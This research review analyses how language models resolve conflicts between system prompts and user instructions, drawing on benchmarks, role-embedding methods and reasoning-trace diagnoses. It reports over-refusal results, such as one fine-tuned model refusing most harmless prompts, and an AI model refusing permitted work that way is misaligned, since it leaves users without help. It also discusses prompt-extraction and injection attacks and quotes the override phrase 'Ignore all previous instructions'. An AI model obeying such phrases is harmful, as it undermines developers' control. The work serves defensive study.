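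The 84.6% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 47.0% in *Control Illusion*, because many of the newer tests are prohibitions, and a model can pass some of them by refusing. A refusal would rarely meet a requirement to write ten sentences about Japan.

IH-BENCHMARK compares direct and indirect requests for something the system prompt forbids. If the word "example" is banned, a direct request might be "Say 'example'", while an indirect one might ask what "e.g." means and request a couple of examples. McCauley and colleagues point out that an indirect request requires the model to recognize that an ordinary-looking task would break the rule. If models often failed to detect such conflicts, compliance with the rule should be much lower for indirect requests, but it averaged 83.1%, against 85.8% for direct ones.

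Models differed in ways the average does not show. The score of the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 fell from 96.3% on direct requests to 86.3% on indirect ones, as expected if it missed some of the subtler conflicts, while Qwen 3 235B's rose from 52.1% to 57.9%. However, indirect requests test detection imperfectly. A model can explain "e.g." and give examples without using the forbidden word, so it may avoid the word by luck. It may also use the word by mistake after deciding to avoid it.

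The type of rule mattered more. Models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A total ban is about as easy to notice, so failure to notice the conflict probably doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps models treat the availability of tools as permission to use them.

Reinforcing the system prompt also helped, as it did in IHEval. For direct requests, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt added clauses that strengthened the rule and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The average fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed an exact refusal. Responses then had to contain that refusal to pass, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

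### Conflicts in other languages

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) introduced XIH-Bench, which repeats the same conflicts in six languages. It divides a model's score under conflict by its score on the same task without the conflict, so 100% means the conflict did not lower the score. Across 13 models, the average for conflicts between system and user instructions was 45.2%. Many of these models are small and open, which helps explain why this average is much lower than IH-BENCHMARK's. GPT-5 stayed above 95% in every language when Moon and colleagues combined these conflicts with others involving tool outputs.

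An instruction's priority should depend on its source, not its language. Yet the average was 52.4% when an English system prompt conflicted with a Hindi user message, and 41.0% when the languages were reversed. Moon and colleagues suggest that instructions in a language the model handles well are easier to enforce and harder to override.

In 12 of the 13 models, compliance was also higher when the two instructions were in different languages, by 3.0 points on average. Moon and colleagues suggest that the change of language helps models keep the instructions apart, which would fit with models losing track of who said what. But most of the gain comes from conflicts between users and tools. When system and user instructions conflict, their figures average 43.9% compliance in the same language and 45.4% in different languages. The kind of confusion between instructions that a change of language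 can fix therefore explains little of the failure to follow system prompts.

### Attacks on the newest models

OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, give figures for direct prompt injection, a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks generated by an automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October 2026, OpenAI reported 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Sol, a failure rate of about 0.01%, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

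These rates cover deliberate attacks, and a model that resists attacks may still follow the user who innocently asks for a shorter answer than the developer wants. When a model fails only once in 10,000 attempts, there are also few wrong answers to study, and the success rate doesn't show whether the model missed the conflict or noticed it and followed the wrong instruction.

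## Whether the model tracks who gave each instruction

A model can't reliably prioritize the system prompt unless it tracks which instructions came from there. Benchmark scores reveal little about this tracking because, besides having a different role, the system prompt comes before the user message and often reads like a policy. Several groups have therefore kept the wording of two conflicting instructions fixed and changed only their positions or roles. If changing only the roles changes which instruction the model follows, the model must be using the role. If it doesn't, the model may have lost track of the source, or may track it but give it no weight.

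### The same conflict with and without a system prompt

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested their 41 pairs of incompatible constraints in four conditions:

- A: the system prompt contains one constraint, and the user only sets a task.
- B: the user's message contains one constraint and the task, with no system prompt.
- C: the system prompt contains one constraint, and the user's message contains the opposing one.
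- D: a single user message contains both constraints.

They combined the pairs with 50 tasks and swapped the two constraints in each pair so that each appeared in both positions. In conditions A and B, all eight models satisfied the constraint at least 94% of the time. In condition C, system compliance rates ranged from 10% to 96%, so the models handle conflicts between instructions that they can all follow very differently.

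The comparison between C and D gives a measure called the System Authority Delta:

SAD = C − D₁

C is the system compliance rate with plain wording, and D₁ is the rate at which the model follows the first instruction when both conflicting instructions are in one user message. A delta of +0.45 means the model follows an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it is in the system prompt than when it is at the start of the user's message.

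| Model | System Authority Delta | Replies that comment on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

The two columns are almost unrelated. Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b have nearly the same delta, but one comments on the conflict about 50 times as often as the other.

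Gemma-3-27B's chat format puts the system prompt in the user's turn, so the model receives nearly the same text in conditions C and D. We therefore can't tell from its delta of +0.02 whether it would respect a system prompt that it could recognize as one.

A negative delta is stranger, because it means the model follows an instruction less often when it is in the system prompt. For example, a model that follows the first instruction 40% of the time when both instructions are in the user's message, but only 11% of the time when the first is moved to the system prompt, would have a delta of −0.29. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call such models "anti-hierarchy".

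The two Llamas also did worst when the user's instruction began with "Ignore all previous instructions", with compliance falling to 2% or less. The three models with clearly positive deltas showed no comparable drop. The phrase should help a model that had merely overlooked the earlier instructions, because it mentions them, but it also tells the model to ignore them, which the Llamas apparently did.

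### What a message boundary does by itself

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that a comparison like the one between C and D changes two things at once. Moving an instruction into the system prompt gives it a new role and also puts the two instructions in separate messages.

They measured the second effect separately, using conflicts between a line from the user and a note saved from an earlier session. Both lines had the user role. The two lines either shared one message with the task or each had its own message. The tests covered 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. The Qwen models ran with reasoning off and on, for a total of 26 configurations.

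Of the replies that followed one of the two lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when the lines shared a message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. The first line's share fell by at least 20 percentage points in every configuration, although nobody's rank had changed.

The System Authority Delta therefore probably underestimates how much models use roles. For gpt-oss-20b, the one model in both studies, separating the messages lowered how often it followed the first line by about 23 points. If the drop is similar in the 41-constraint benchmark, the effect of the system role itself is about +0.43 rather than +0.20. This estimate is rough because the tasks differ and only one of the studies excludes replies that follow neither instruction.

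The same correction could bring the negative deltas up to zero or above. This is a guess, because Laddha and colleagues tested no Llama models, but a 29-point drop is well within the range they found from separating the messages. It is too early to conclude that the Llamas give system prompts less weight because they are system prompts.

### Role, label and order

To isolate the effect of the message's role, Laddha and colleagues sent the same policy text, which included the label "Operator policy for this deployment," as either a system message (a developer message for gpt-oss) or a user message. The policy conflicted with a line from the user, a tool result or a saved note, and each instruction had its own message.

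When the policy came after the conflicting line, gpt-oss followed the policy about 88% of the time if it was a developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time if it was labelled user text. The wording and position were the same in both cases, so the model must have been using the message's role.

When the policy came first, the results depended on the task. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, the real system message did worse than the labelled text in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. The position of the tool descriptions confounds this comparison. The chat software writes them into the system or developer turn, so the real system message sits beside them, while the labelled text comes after them. In formatting tasks, which offer no tools, the drop didn't appear in any configuration, and for gpt-oss the real system message did better than the labelled text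 by 11 to 14 points.

The Qwen models mostly followed the latest message. When two lines from the user, a tool or a saved note conflicted, Qwen 3 followed the later one 69% to 89% of the time, with each pair tested in both orders. It followed a policy in the system prompt, which always came first in this test, only 6% to 17% of the time. Qwen 3 therefore showed no sign of prioritizing the system prompt over later messages, and moving the policy to the end of the conversation raised the rate at which the model followed it by 20 to 48 percentage points.

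A model would behave this way if it applied OpenAI's rule for instructions of equal rank to every source. But Qwen 3 may still represent the source of each instruction accurately and follow the latest message anyway, which would be a resolution failure if it also detects the conflict.

In the same test, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b followed the policy 63% and 76% of the time. These figures again exclude replies that chose neither side. Counting replies in which the model took no action lowers them to 35% and 51%. When Laddha and colleagues embedded the instructions in longer, realistic passages, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words, the policy's win rate fell by 15 to 30 points in gpt-oss. In Qwen, it rose in some cases and fell in others.

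### Rank stated in words

Perhaps models can rank instructions but don't connect a role marker with rank. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in one user message and gave them different social standing. The higher-status instruction came from a CEO rather than an intern, came from a paper in *Nature* rather than a personal blog, or had the support of a majority (such as 90% of surveyed experts) rather than a minority. The table compares the percentage of responses that followed the higher-status instruction with the earlier results for system prompts.

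| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more reliably to social hierarchies than to the system role, perhaps because such hierarchies are common in their training text. Qwen's rise from 10.1% to 47.0% is the most striking case, but it may have little to do with status. The experiment balanced both the order of the instructions and which one had the higher status, so a model that ignored status would follow the higher-status and lower-status instructions equally often and could score anything up to 50%, including Qwen's 47.0%.

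Its 10.1% was measured with the user's instruction in a separate, later message. Putting both instructions in one message removes that disadvantage, which alone could account for much of the rise. Laddha and colleagues similarly criticize the study's baseline without roles, which removes the message boundary along with the role.

GPT-4o-mini's results are more convincing than Claude's, because all three social framings took it above 50%. Claude's 53.2% is the average of 75.6% with the instructions in one order and 30.8% in the other, so order affected Claude far more than majority support did.

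Even if the effect is real, it might come from persuasion rather than rank. The support of 90% of experts is a reason to think an instruction is a good idea, but it doesn't give anyone the right to command. A CEO's authority over an intern is much more like a developer's authority over a user, yet it had less effect than majority support in all three models. That fits persuasion better than rank, although the wording about majority support may have had more effect just because it was more emphatic.

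Laddha and colleagues ran a cleaner test, which stated the rank of each instruction but gave no other reason to prefer one. The system or developer message said that lower priority numbers take precedence. Two identically labeled user messages then gave conflicting instructions, each with a priority number. The smallest Qwen models did little better than chance. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning on, followed the rule in 98.5% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions. But the same model followed a system policy over a later line only 34.7% of the time.

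The test shows that Qwen3.5-27B can use a stated rank to choose between two instructions, so its failures with system prompts can't come from a general inability to do so. In those cases, the model may have missed the conflict, which the test's precedence rule warned it to expect. It may also have lost track of who gave each instruction, or not treated the system role as a rank. The test helps with all three problems at once, so the model's success doesn't show which of them caused the failures.

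Stating the rank doesn't fully solve the problem either. Qwen3.5-27B's score falls to 87.1% if replies that followed neither instruction count as failures. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a harder version, in which tags can give any stretch of text its own privilege level. The benchmark has up to twelve levels, and the best of 13 models scored 42.7%, according to Laddha and colleagues. On the benchmark's coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% without reasoning and 60.9% with a high level of reasoning.

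### Shortcuts that pass for knowing the source

Training can improve a model's test results without teaching it to use roles. Wang and colleagues studied how this happens after their GPT-3.5 experiment showed a model refusing regardless of who gave the override. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's message could be read either as input for that task or as a separate instruction. For instance, the system prompt might ask whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user might write "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical". The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't pass the later tests by memorizing what attacks look like.

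This raised the model's success rate from 10% to 90% against one set of attacks, which try to extract the system prompt by asking for a summary. But the model had learned which kinds of task to treat as instructions, regardless of who gave them. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the outputs hardly changed.

They added swapped examples to the training data, which raised success against a harder set of extraction attacks from 33% to 96%. They then found a second shortcut when they put harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system prompt. In a password-checking task, this reduced accuracy under attack from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the main instruction reduced accuracy much less.

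Inserting empty tokens had a similar effect, and so did changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence, so the sentences' meaning was not the cause. Wang and colleagues infer that the model gave priority to whatever was closest to the start of the text and treated everything after it, including the main instruction and the user's message, as equal.

If a deployed model uses this shortcut, it will follow short system prompts and fail on long ones. These failures could easily be mistaken for resolution failures, since the model may have read both instructions and chosen the user's, but the actual error would be that it misidentified who gave an instruction.

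Wang and colleagues tried to make the roles easier to tell apart by leaving a large gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message. Without the swapped examples, the gap raised Llama's success on the harder extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, while training the role markers raised it only to 35%. But on attacks meant to force the reply "Access Granted", the gap raised success only from 33% to 37%.

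### Marking every token with its role

A more direct approach builds the role into every token. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "translate" normally has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or the user, so the model must infer the source from role markers that may be thousands of tokens away.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list of numbers that depends only on the role:

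input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

The model learns four role embeddings during fine-tuning, one each for system instructions, user instructions, outside data and its own output. As a result, "translate" in a system prompt has a different input representation from "translate" in a user message.

When Llama-2-13B was fine-tuned on data without attacks, its average resistance to instructions hidden in outside data was 66% with role embeddings, up from 51% with special tokens that mark each section. The gain was largest, from 7% to 40%, against attacks that forge the end of the model's reply and then add a new instruction. These attacks make outside text look as if it came from someone else, so better source attribution should help most against them. In a second set of experiments, which included attacks by users, average robustness rose by up to 19 points. Wu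 and colleagues tested only models with 8 or 13 billion parameters, in single-turn conversations.

Later results are mixed. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained six models with role embeddings, again on data without attacks. They measured how often each model followed an unrelated instruction placed among its instructions but ignored the same instruction placed in the data. Role embeddings did not consistently improve on section markers combined with a prompt explaining which parts were instructions.

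A model could receive perfect information about the source of its input and lose some of it before choosing a response. In Llama-3.1-8B with role embeddings, a linear probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about what it was in an ordinary model. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends role embeddings by learning adjustments for individual tokens as well as for whole roles.

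Zverev and colleagues instead rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, which turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). With this change, models scored 12 to 44 points higher than ordinary models at separating instructions from data. They then took 1,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in the data and removed the rotation from that instruction alone. The model followed it almost twice as often, although its words and position were unchanged. In this model, at least, the rotation that marks text as data directly affects which instructions the model follows. The experiment has only two roles, instructions and data, so it doesn't show whether the model would rank a developer above a user.

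Better source information can also change how a model fails. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a five-level hierarchy with and without role embeddings. The two versions performed similarly on conflicts, satisfying the higher-ranking instruction in 71.9% of cases with role embeddings and 67.7% without. But the version without them refused 57.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for the other, a difference that a test made up only of conflicts would have missed. The proposed explanation is that the model without role embeddings could detect where each section began and ended but not identify its level, so it refused by default.

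## Asking models directly whether instructions conflict

Another way to test whether a model can detect a conflict is to show it the instructions and ask if they conflict. Several groups have compared models' answers with how the same models behave when given the instructions as an ordinary task. Strong models recognize most conflicts when asked, but while doing the task they often don't mention them, or they follow the wrong instruction.

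### Conflicts within one message

He et al. built ConInstruct from 100 short requests, such as one for an email asking for a product demo. GPT-4o added requirements about content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, which brought the average request to 139 words. It then added requirements that contradict these, covering nine types of conflict. Some conflicts are between requirements of the same kind, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten, while others are between different kinds, such as opening an email with "I hope this message finds you well" and avoiding the word "message" in the opening sentence.

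Human annotators corrected GPT-4o's work and revised any debatable conflicts. For example, asking for a "brief" email doesn't clearly conflict with asking for 150 to 200 words. Adding one contradictory requirement at a time produced 864 requests with a single conflict each, to compare with the 100 that had none.

Both sides of every conflict are in the user's message, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't apply.

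In the detection test, He and colleagues asked 18 models whether each request contained conflicting constraints. The models had to give an explanation and then answer yes or no. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had the highest average F1 score, 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 87.3%.

Six models then received conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. When a request contained one or two conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in another 9% it pointed out the conflict, chose how to resolve it and answered. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest F1 score for detecting conflicts, did so in 96%.

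Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out conflicts more often when a request contained more of them, and it answered without comment in only 16% of cases with five or six conflicts. Qwen2.5-32B showed no such increase. It mentioned almost no conflicts while doing the task, even though, when asked directly, it detected a conflict in nearly every request that contained more than two.

### What the F1 score hides

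In this test, precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of conflicts that get a "yes". The F1 score is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

He and colleagues scored each type of conflict separately. Seven of the nine test sets contain 100 requests with a conflict and the same 100 without. A model that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 on these sets:

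F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667

The other two sets contain only 94 and 70 conflicts, so always answering "yes" would score 65.3% and 58.3% on them. The average over all nine is

(7 × 66.7 + 65.3 + 58.3) / 9 ≈ 65.6

Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.9%, well above the 49.4% that He and colleagues give for random guessing. But a model that never read the requests could also have scored 65.9%, so the result is not evidence that Llama-3.1-8B detects conflicts.

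We worked out the rates in the middle columns below from each model's nine separate scores. The same 100 conflict-free requests appear in every set, so a model must have the same number of false alarms in all nine, and only one number fits all its scores. The last column is for ordinary tasks with one or two conflicts.

| Model | Average F1 | Conflicts detected when asked | False alarms when asked | Answered the task without comment |
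|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 92% | 8% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.3% | 99% | 26% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 85% | 13% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1% | 64% | 2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9% | 81% | 62% | not tested |
| Always "yes" | 65.6% | 100% | 100% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about 1% of the conflicts, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1. Its F1 score is lower only because it also flagged conflicts in a quarter of the conflict-free requests. Some of those false alarms may be defensible, since the annotators could have overlooked a tension in a request with so many requirements.

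Llama-3.1-8B does have a weak ability to detect conflicts, since it answered "yes" more often when there was one (81%) than when there wasn't (62%). A model can also detect some conflicts despite a low F1 score. On conflicts between a keyword and a phrase, like the one over the word "message", Qwen2.5-32B scored 39.4%, far below the score for always answering "yes". But it detected 25 of these 100 conflicts with only 2 false alarms, so it was usually right when it answered "yes".

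False alarms also matter for the persona experiment by Lee and colleagues. Of their five models, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap between mentioning the conflict when asked about it, which it did almost every time, and mentioning it during a task, which it rarely did. But Llama-3.1-8B also reports conflicts in 62% of conflict-free requests, so it might have given much the same answer about two compatible personas. It may not have mentioned the conflict during the task because it had not detected one.

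### Telling a model to look for conflicts

He and colleagues also tried prefacing the request with a prompt that told the model to check for conflicting constraints, ask for clarification if it found any, and otherwise carry out the request. When the request contained one conflict, GPT-4o asked for clarification 96% of the time, up from 1% without the prompt. But it also reported a conflict in 40% of the conflict-free requests, all of which it had previously just carried out.

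| Model | Asked for clarification without the prompt | Asked for clarification with the prompt | False alarms with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

GPT-4o's rise to 96% could mean that the prompt made it detect conflicts it had been missing, or that it had already been detecting many of them and the prompt allowed it to stop and report them. The false alarms suggest that the prompt also lowered its threshold for calling something a conflict, since its false alarm rate on the same requests was only 13% in the yes-or-no test.

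### A system prompt that recedes into the distance

ConInstruct leaves open whether models can detect conflicts between a system prompt and a user's request. Kariyappa and Suh tested this with Gemma-4-31B. The system prompt listed ordinary rules about tone, privacy and safety, including "Only respond in English." After some unrelated conversation, the user asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French.

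Gemma stayed in English 61.7% of the time with one turn of unrelated conversation (a user message and a reply), and never with eight turns.

In a separate run, Kariyappa and Suh appended a system message to ask Gemma whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. Gemma's answers were nearly perfect at every length, as they were when it was asked whether its own reply had violated such an instruction.

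If we take these answers at face value, Gemma could still find the English-only rule after eight turns, so an inability to retrieve it can't explain why compliance collapsed. The collapse looks more like a detection failure than a resolution failure. A model could easily fail to recall a rule from many messages ago. If it does notice the conflict, it has no obvious reason to prefer the user's instruction more often after unrelated chat. But distance might also weaken the rule's influence on a model that still notices it.

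The near-perfect answers may not show that Gemma can detect conflicts, because the question included a reply template with "conflict_detected" already set to "true". Gemma was supposed to use "false" only if the message was compatible with all higher-priority instructions. Kariyappa and Suh report no results for conversations without a conflict, so Gemma could have scored 100% by copying the template.

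### The input check

A larger experiment in the same study avoids both problems. Kariyappa and Suh built IHEval-Long from the single-turn conflicts in IHEval. They kept each system prompt, conflicting user message and grading program, and inserted 0, 4 or 8 turns from an ordinary chat dataset between the two instructions. Any change in compliance as the conversation gets longer therefore comes from the added turns, not from a different conflict.

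Each length has 541 conflicts over rules that a program can check, such as capitals, bullet counts and required words. In another 1,860, which concern safety, users try to extract protected text or talk the model into granting access. Kariyappa and Suh also built control conversations the same way, except that the user's final message is compatible with the system prompt.

They then used a second copy of each model to check the conversation as input. Its prompt gives the order of priority and asks whether the latest message conflicts with an earlier, higher-ranked instruction. The reply must identify both instructions, and this time the template doesn't fill in the answer. The check is meant to trigger warnings, which greatly reduce rule-following failures, but its detection rates also show how often each model recognizes a conflict when asked directly.

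| Model | Rule conflicts detected | False alarms on rules | Safety conflicts detected | False alarms on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.6% | 0.2% | 96.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% | 93.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Gemma missed 2 of the 541 rule conflicts and raised one false alarm in 541 controls. A general tendency to answer "yes" would have caused many more false alarms, so Gemma can clearly detect conflicts between system and user when asked. The false alarm rates are slightly too low because they leave out alerts that a judge model considered defensible. The detection rates may also be slightly too low because replies in the wrong format count as misses.

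The wording and setting of the question also affect the result, so a detection rate measured with one question may not hold for another. In a different check, the copy saw a draft response and judged whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction and whether the draft violated one. The first judgment is the same one made in the input check, but here Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected only 88.7% of rule conflicts, and its false alarms on safety rose from 0.4% to 20.8%.

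### Does the question do the detecting?

A correct answer to a direct question shows that the model can detect the conflict, but the question itself may have prompted it to look. The input check also points the model to the latest message and the instructions before it. During this check, the model doesn't have to do the user's task, which might otherwise distract it from the conflict.

Prompting a model to compare its instructions can change what it does. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) added a hint to the system prompt, asking models to think step by step about how the system prompt and the user's message relate. With the hint, Qwen3-8B's reasoning covered this relationship more often. Its score on IHEval's conflicts rose from 34.8% to 46.5%, and the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score rose from 71.1% to 91.0%.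 Scores on tasks without a conflict barely changed.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could evidently handle many conflicts that it got wrong without the hint, as we would expect if it often failed to look for them. But the hint also stated that the system prompt takes precedence, so it may instead have corrected how the model ranked the instructions. The hint also didn't help every model; Phi-4-mini-reasoning stayed at about 20%.

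Work on questions with false or contradictory premises supports the objection more directly, because these questions involve no order of priority. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on such questions and found that most relied heavily on an explicit prompt to spot the errors. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models recommendation requests based on flawed premises, and on average they detected the flaw without prompting in about 52% of cases. Once they had detected it, most were fairly good at locating it and choosing how to respond, so the main weakness was unprompted detection.

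Tests that don't ask about conflicts directly have the reverse problem, since they usually count only what the model writes. *VCIFBench* (2026) gave models contradictory instructions about videos and counted a conflict as detected only if the response explicitly said that the requirements couldn't all be met. Only 60 of 1,000 responses said this, and no model said it for 65 of the 100 instructions. By that measure, Qwen2.5-32B would detect almost no conflicts in ConInstruct, although it recognized 64% of single conflicts when asked.

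Direct questions therefore probably overstate how often models notice conflicts on their own, while unprompted comments understate it. GPT-4o commented on 2% of ConInstruct's single conflicts during the task and detected 85% when asked. The share it noticed during the task presumably lies between those two figures.

When a model misses a conflict it was asked about directly, the result is easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6's input check missed about a fifth of the safety conflicts, even with a prompt that described what to look for. If the model also obeys the user in one of those conversations, it probably does so because it didn't detect the conflict, provided that the check's reply was in the right format.

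### Comparing answers on the same conflict

Average rates don't show whether a model breaks the hierarchy in the same conflicts that it fails to detect. Suppose a model detects 80 of 100 conflicts when asked, and follows the system prompt in 80 of the 100 during the task. If the 20 conflicts where it doesn't follow the system prompt are the same 20 it can't detect, inability to detect might explain all of those failures. But it explains none of them if the model detected all 20 of those conflicts when asked.

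To find out, researchers would need to record both results for each conflict. The averages settle the matter only when one of them is extreme, because

failures on conflicts the model can detect ≥ all failures − conflicts it can't detect

In the invented example, this minimum is 20 − 20 = 0, so the averages don't show whether any failures were on conflicts the model can detect. In the English-only test with eight turns, Gemma failed every time and detected nearly every conflict. If the detection figure is sound, almost all its failures must be on conflicts it can detect.

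Even with results for each conflict, a link between detection and compliance wouldn't prove that one causes the other, since subtle conflicts may be hard both to detect and to resolve.

Researchers would learn more by asking several questions about each conflict than by asking for a single yes or no. For the post about Japan, they could ask the model what lengths its instructions require, whether one post can meet both requirements, who set each one, and which should take priority. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the conversation, since answering one could help the model answer the next. Researchers should also ask the same questions about matching conversations without a conflict, to measure false alarms, and repeat each question several times, because a model's answers vary.

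Chen and colleagues examined responses that carried out neither the system prompt's task nor the user's. For each one, they compared the model's stated interpretation of the tasks, its stated choice between them and its final answer. In Gemma-4-12B, 53.9% of these failures came from misidentifying the tasks or their inputs and 6.2% from choosing the wrong task. In the remaining 39.9%, the model chose correctly but got the answer wrong. This breakdown excludes responses that did what the user asked.

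For those responses, a model might answer every question correctly, including which instruction should take priority, and still write four sentences about Japan when given the task. It would have known enough to comply, but its answers to separate questions can't show whether it didn't think about the conflict while writing the post or noticed it and followed the user anyway.

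## Locating the failure in a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes its trace while working on the user's task, so the trace can show whether the model mentioned a conflict unprompted. Kariyappa and Suh used traces to find the stage at which each failure began, and that stage varied with the model, the kind of conflict and the length of the conversation.

### From a failed response to a diagnosis

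The method needs conversations in which researchers already know which two instructions conflict and which has priority. It then has five steps:

1. The model responds once, and the researchers keep both its trace and its final response.
2. A program checks whether the response follows the system prompt. If it does, the case counts as a success and nobody examines the trace.
3. A language model acting as judge decides whether the failure was fair. This removes cases in which the program enforced something that the system prompt didn't clearly require.
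4. In a second call, the judge receives the two conflicting messages, their order of priority, the trace and the response. It answers four yes-or-no questions about the trace: whether it identifies the system prompt's instruction, whether it identifies the user's, whether it recognizes that they conflict, and whether it applies the right priority.
5. A fixed rule converts these answers into the first stage that broke: identification, resolution or realization.

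Suppose a model writes a four-sentence post about Japan although the system prompt requires at least 10 sentences. If the model never mentions the 10-sentence minimum in its trace, the failure is at identification. If it writes that the two length requirements conflict and chooses the user's because it came later, the failure is at resolution. If it writes that the system prompt takes priority and plans 10 sentences, the failure is at realization.

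### What the traces showed

Kariyappa and Suh diagnosed failures in Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using IHEval-Long. They ran 7,203 conversations per model, with 0, 4 or 8 turns of unrelated chat between the two instructions.

With no intervening turns, Qwen's failures on rules were mostly resolution failures. As conversations got longer, it failed more often, and identification failures became the larger problem. Gemma failed relatively rarely on rules, but its failures also shifted toward identification. This fits the English-only test, in which Gemma stopped complying after eight turns but could still report the conflict when asked. In both experiments, more intervening turns seem to make the model less likely to mention the rule unprompted.

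Better recall might fix fewer failures than the number of identification failures suggests, because each failure gets only one label and an early error can hide a later one. In an invented example, a model facing 100 short conversations resolves 30 conflicts wrongly and has no other failures. In the long versions, it forgets the system prompt's rule in 40 conversations, including 12 of those 30. This gives 40 identification failures and 18 resolution failures. Reminding the model of the rule would fix only 28 of the 40, because it would still resolve the other 12 conflicts wrongly, as it did in the short versions.

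The pattern for safety conflicts was different. Gemma remained highly compliant at every length. Qwen failed more often and mainly at resolution. Claude's failures increased modestly with length and were mostly at realization, so its traces usually contained the right decision even when it failed.

### Two rules for an unnoticed conflict

Kariyappa and Suh are inconsistent about an important case, in which the model mentions both instructions in its trace but does not detect that they conflict. This is a resolution failure under their formal definition but an identification failure under their appendix, which applies that label whenever the judge answers "no" to any of the first three questions.

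The two rules agree on some traces of the Japan example and disagree on others:

| Trace before a four-sentence post | Formal definition | Appendix rule | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the minimum of 10 | Identification | Identification | Detection |
| Mentions both lengths but no clash, and plans 4 sentences | Resolution | Identification | Detection |
| Notes the clash and chooses the user's length | Resolution | Resolution | Resolution |
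| Notes the clash but attributes both lengths to the user | Resolution | Resolution | Resolution |
| Plans 10 sentences without mentioning the user's limit | Realization | Identification | Realization |

The choice of rule could reverse the main finding of a study like this. Suppose that of 100 failures, 20 traces omit the system prompt's instruction, 50 mention both instructions without noticing the clash, and 30 notice it and side with the user. The formal definition counts only the first 20 as identification failures and the other 80 as resolution failures. The appendix rule also counts the 50 unnoticed clashes as identification failures, so the split becomes 70 to 30. Someone reading only the totals would conclude under the formal definition that the model mostly resolves conflicts wrongly, and under the appendix rule that it mostly misses them.

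Kariyappa and Suh probably used the appendix rule to produce the published results. The judge's prompt asks for an overall label, in wording close to the formal definition, but they write that they recomputed the labels from the judge's separate answers. If they used the appendix rule, a resolution failure is good evidence that Qwen recognized the conflict and then applied the wrong priority, since the judge found both in each trace. If they used the formal definition, an unknown share of the resolution failures would be missed conflicts.

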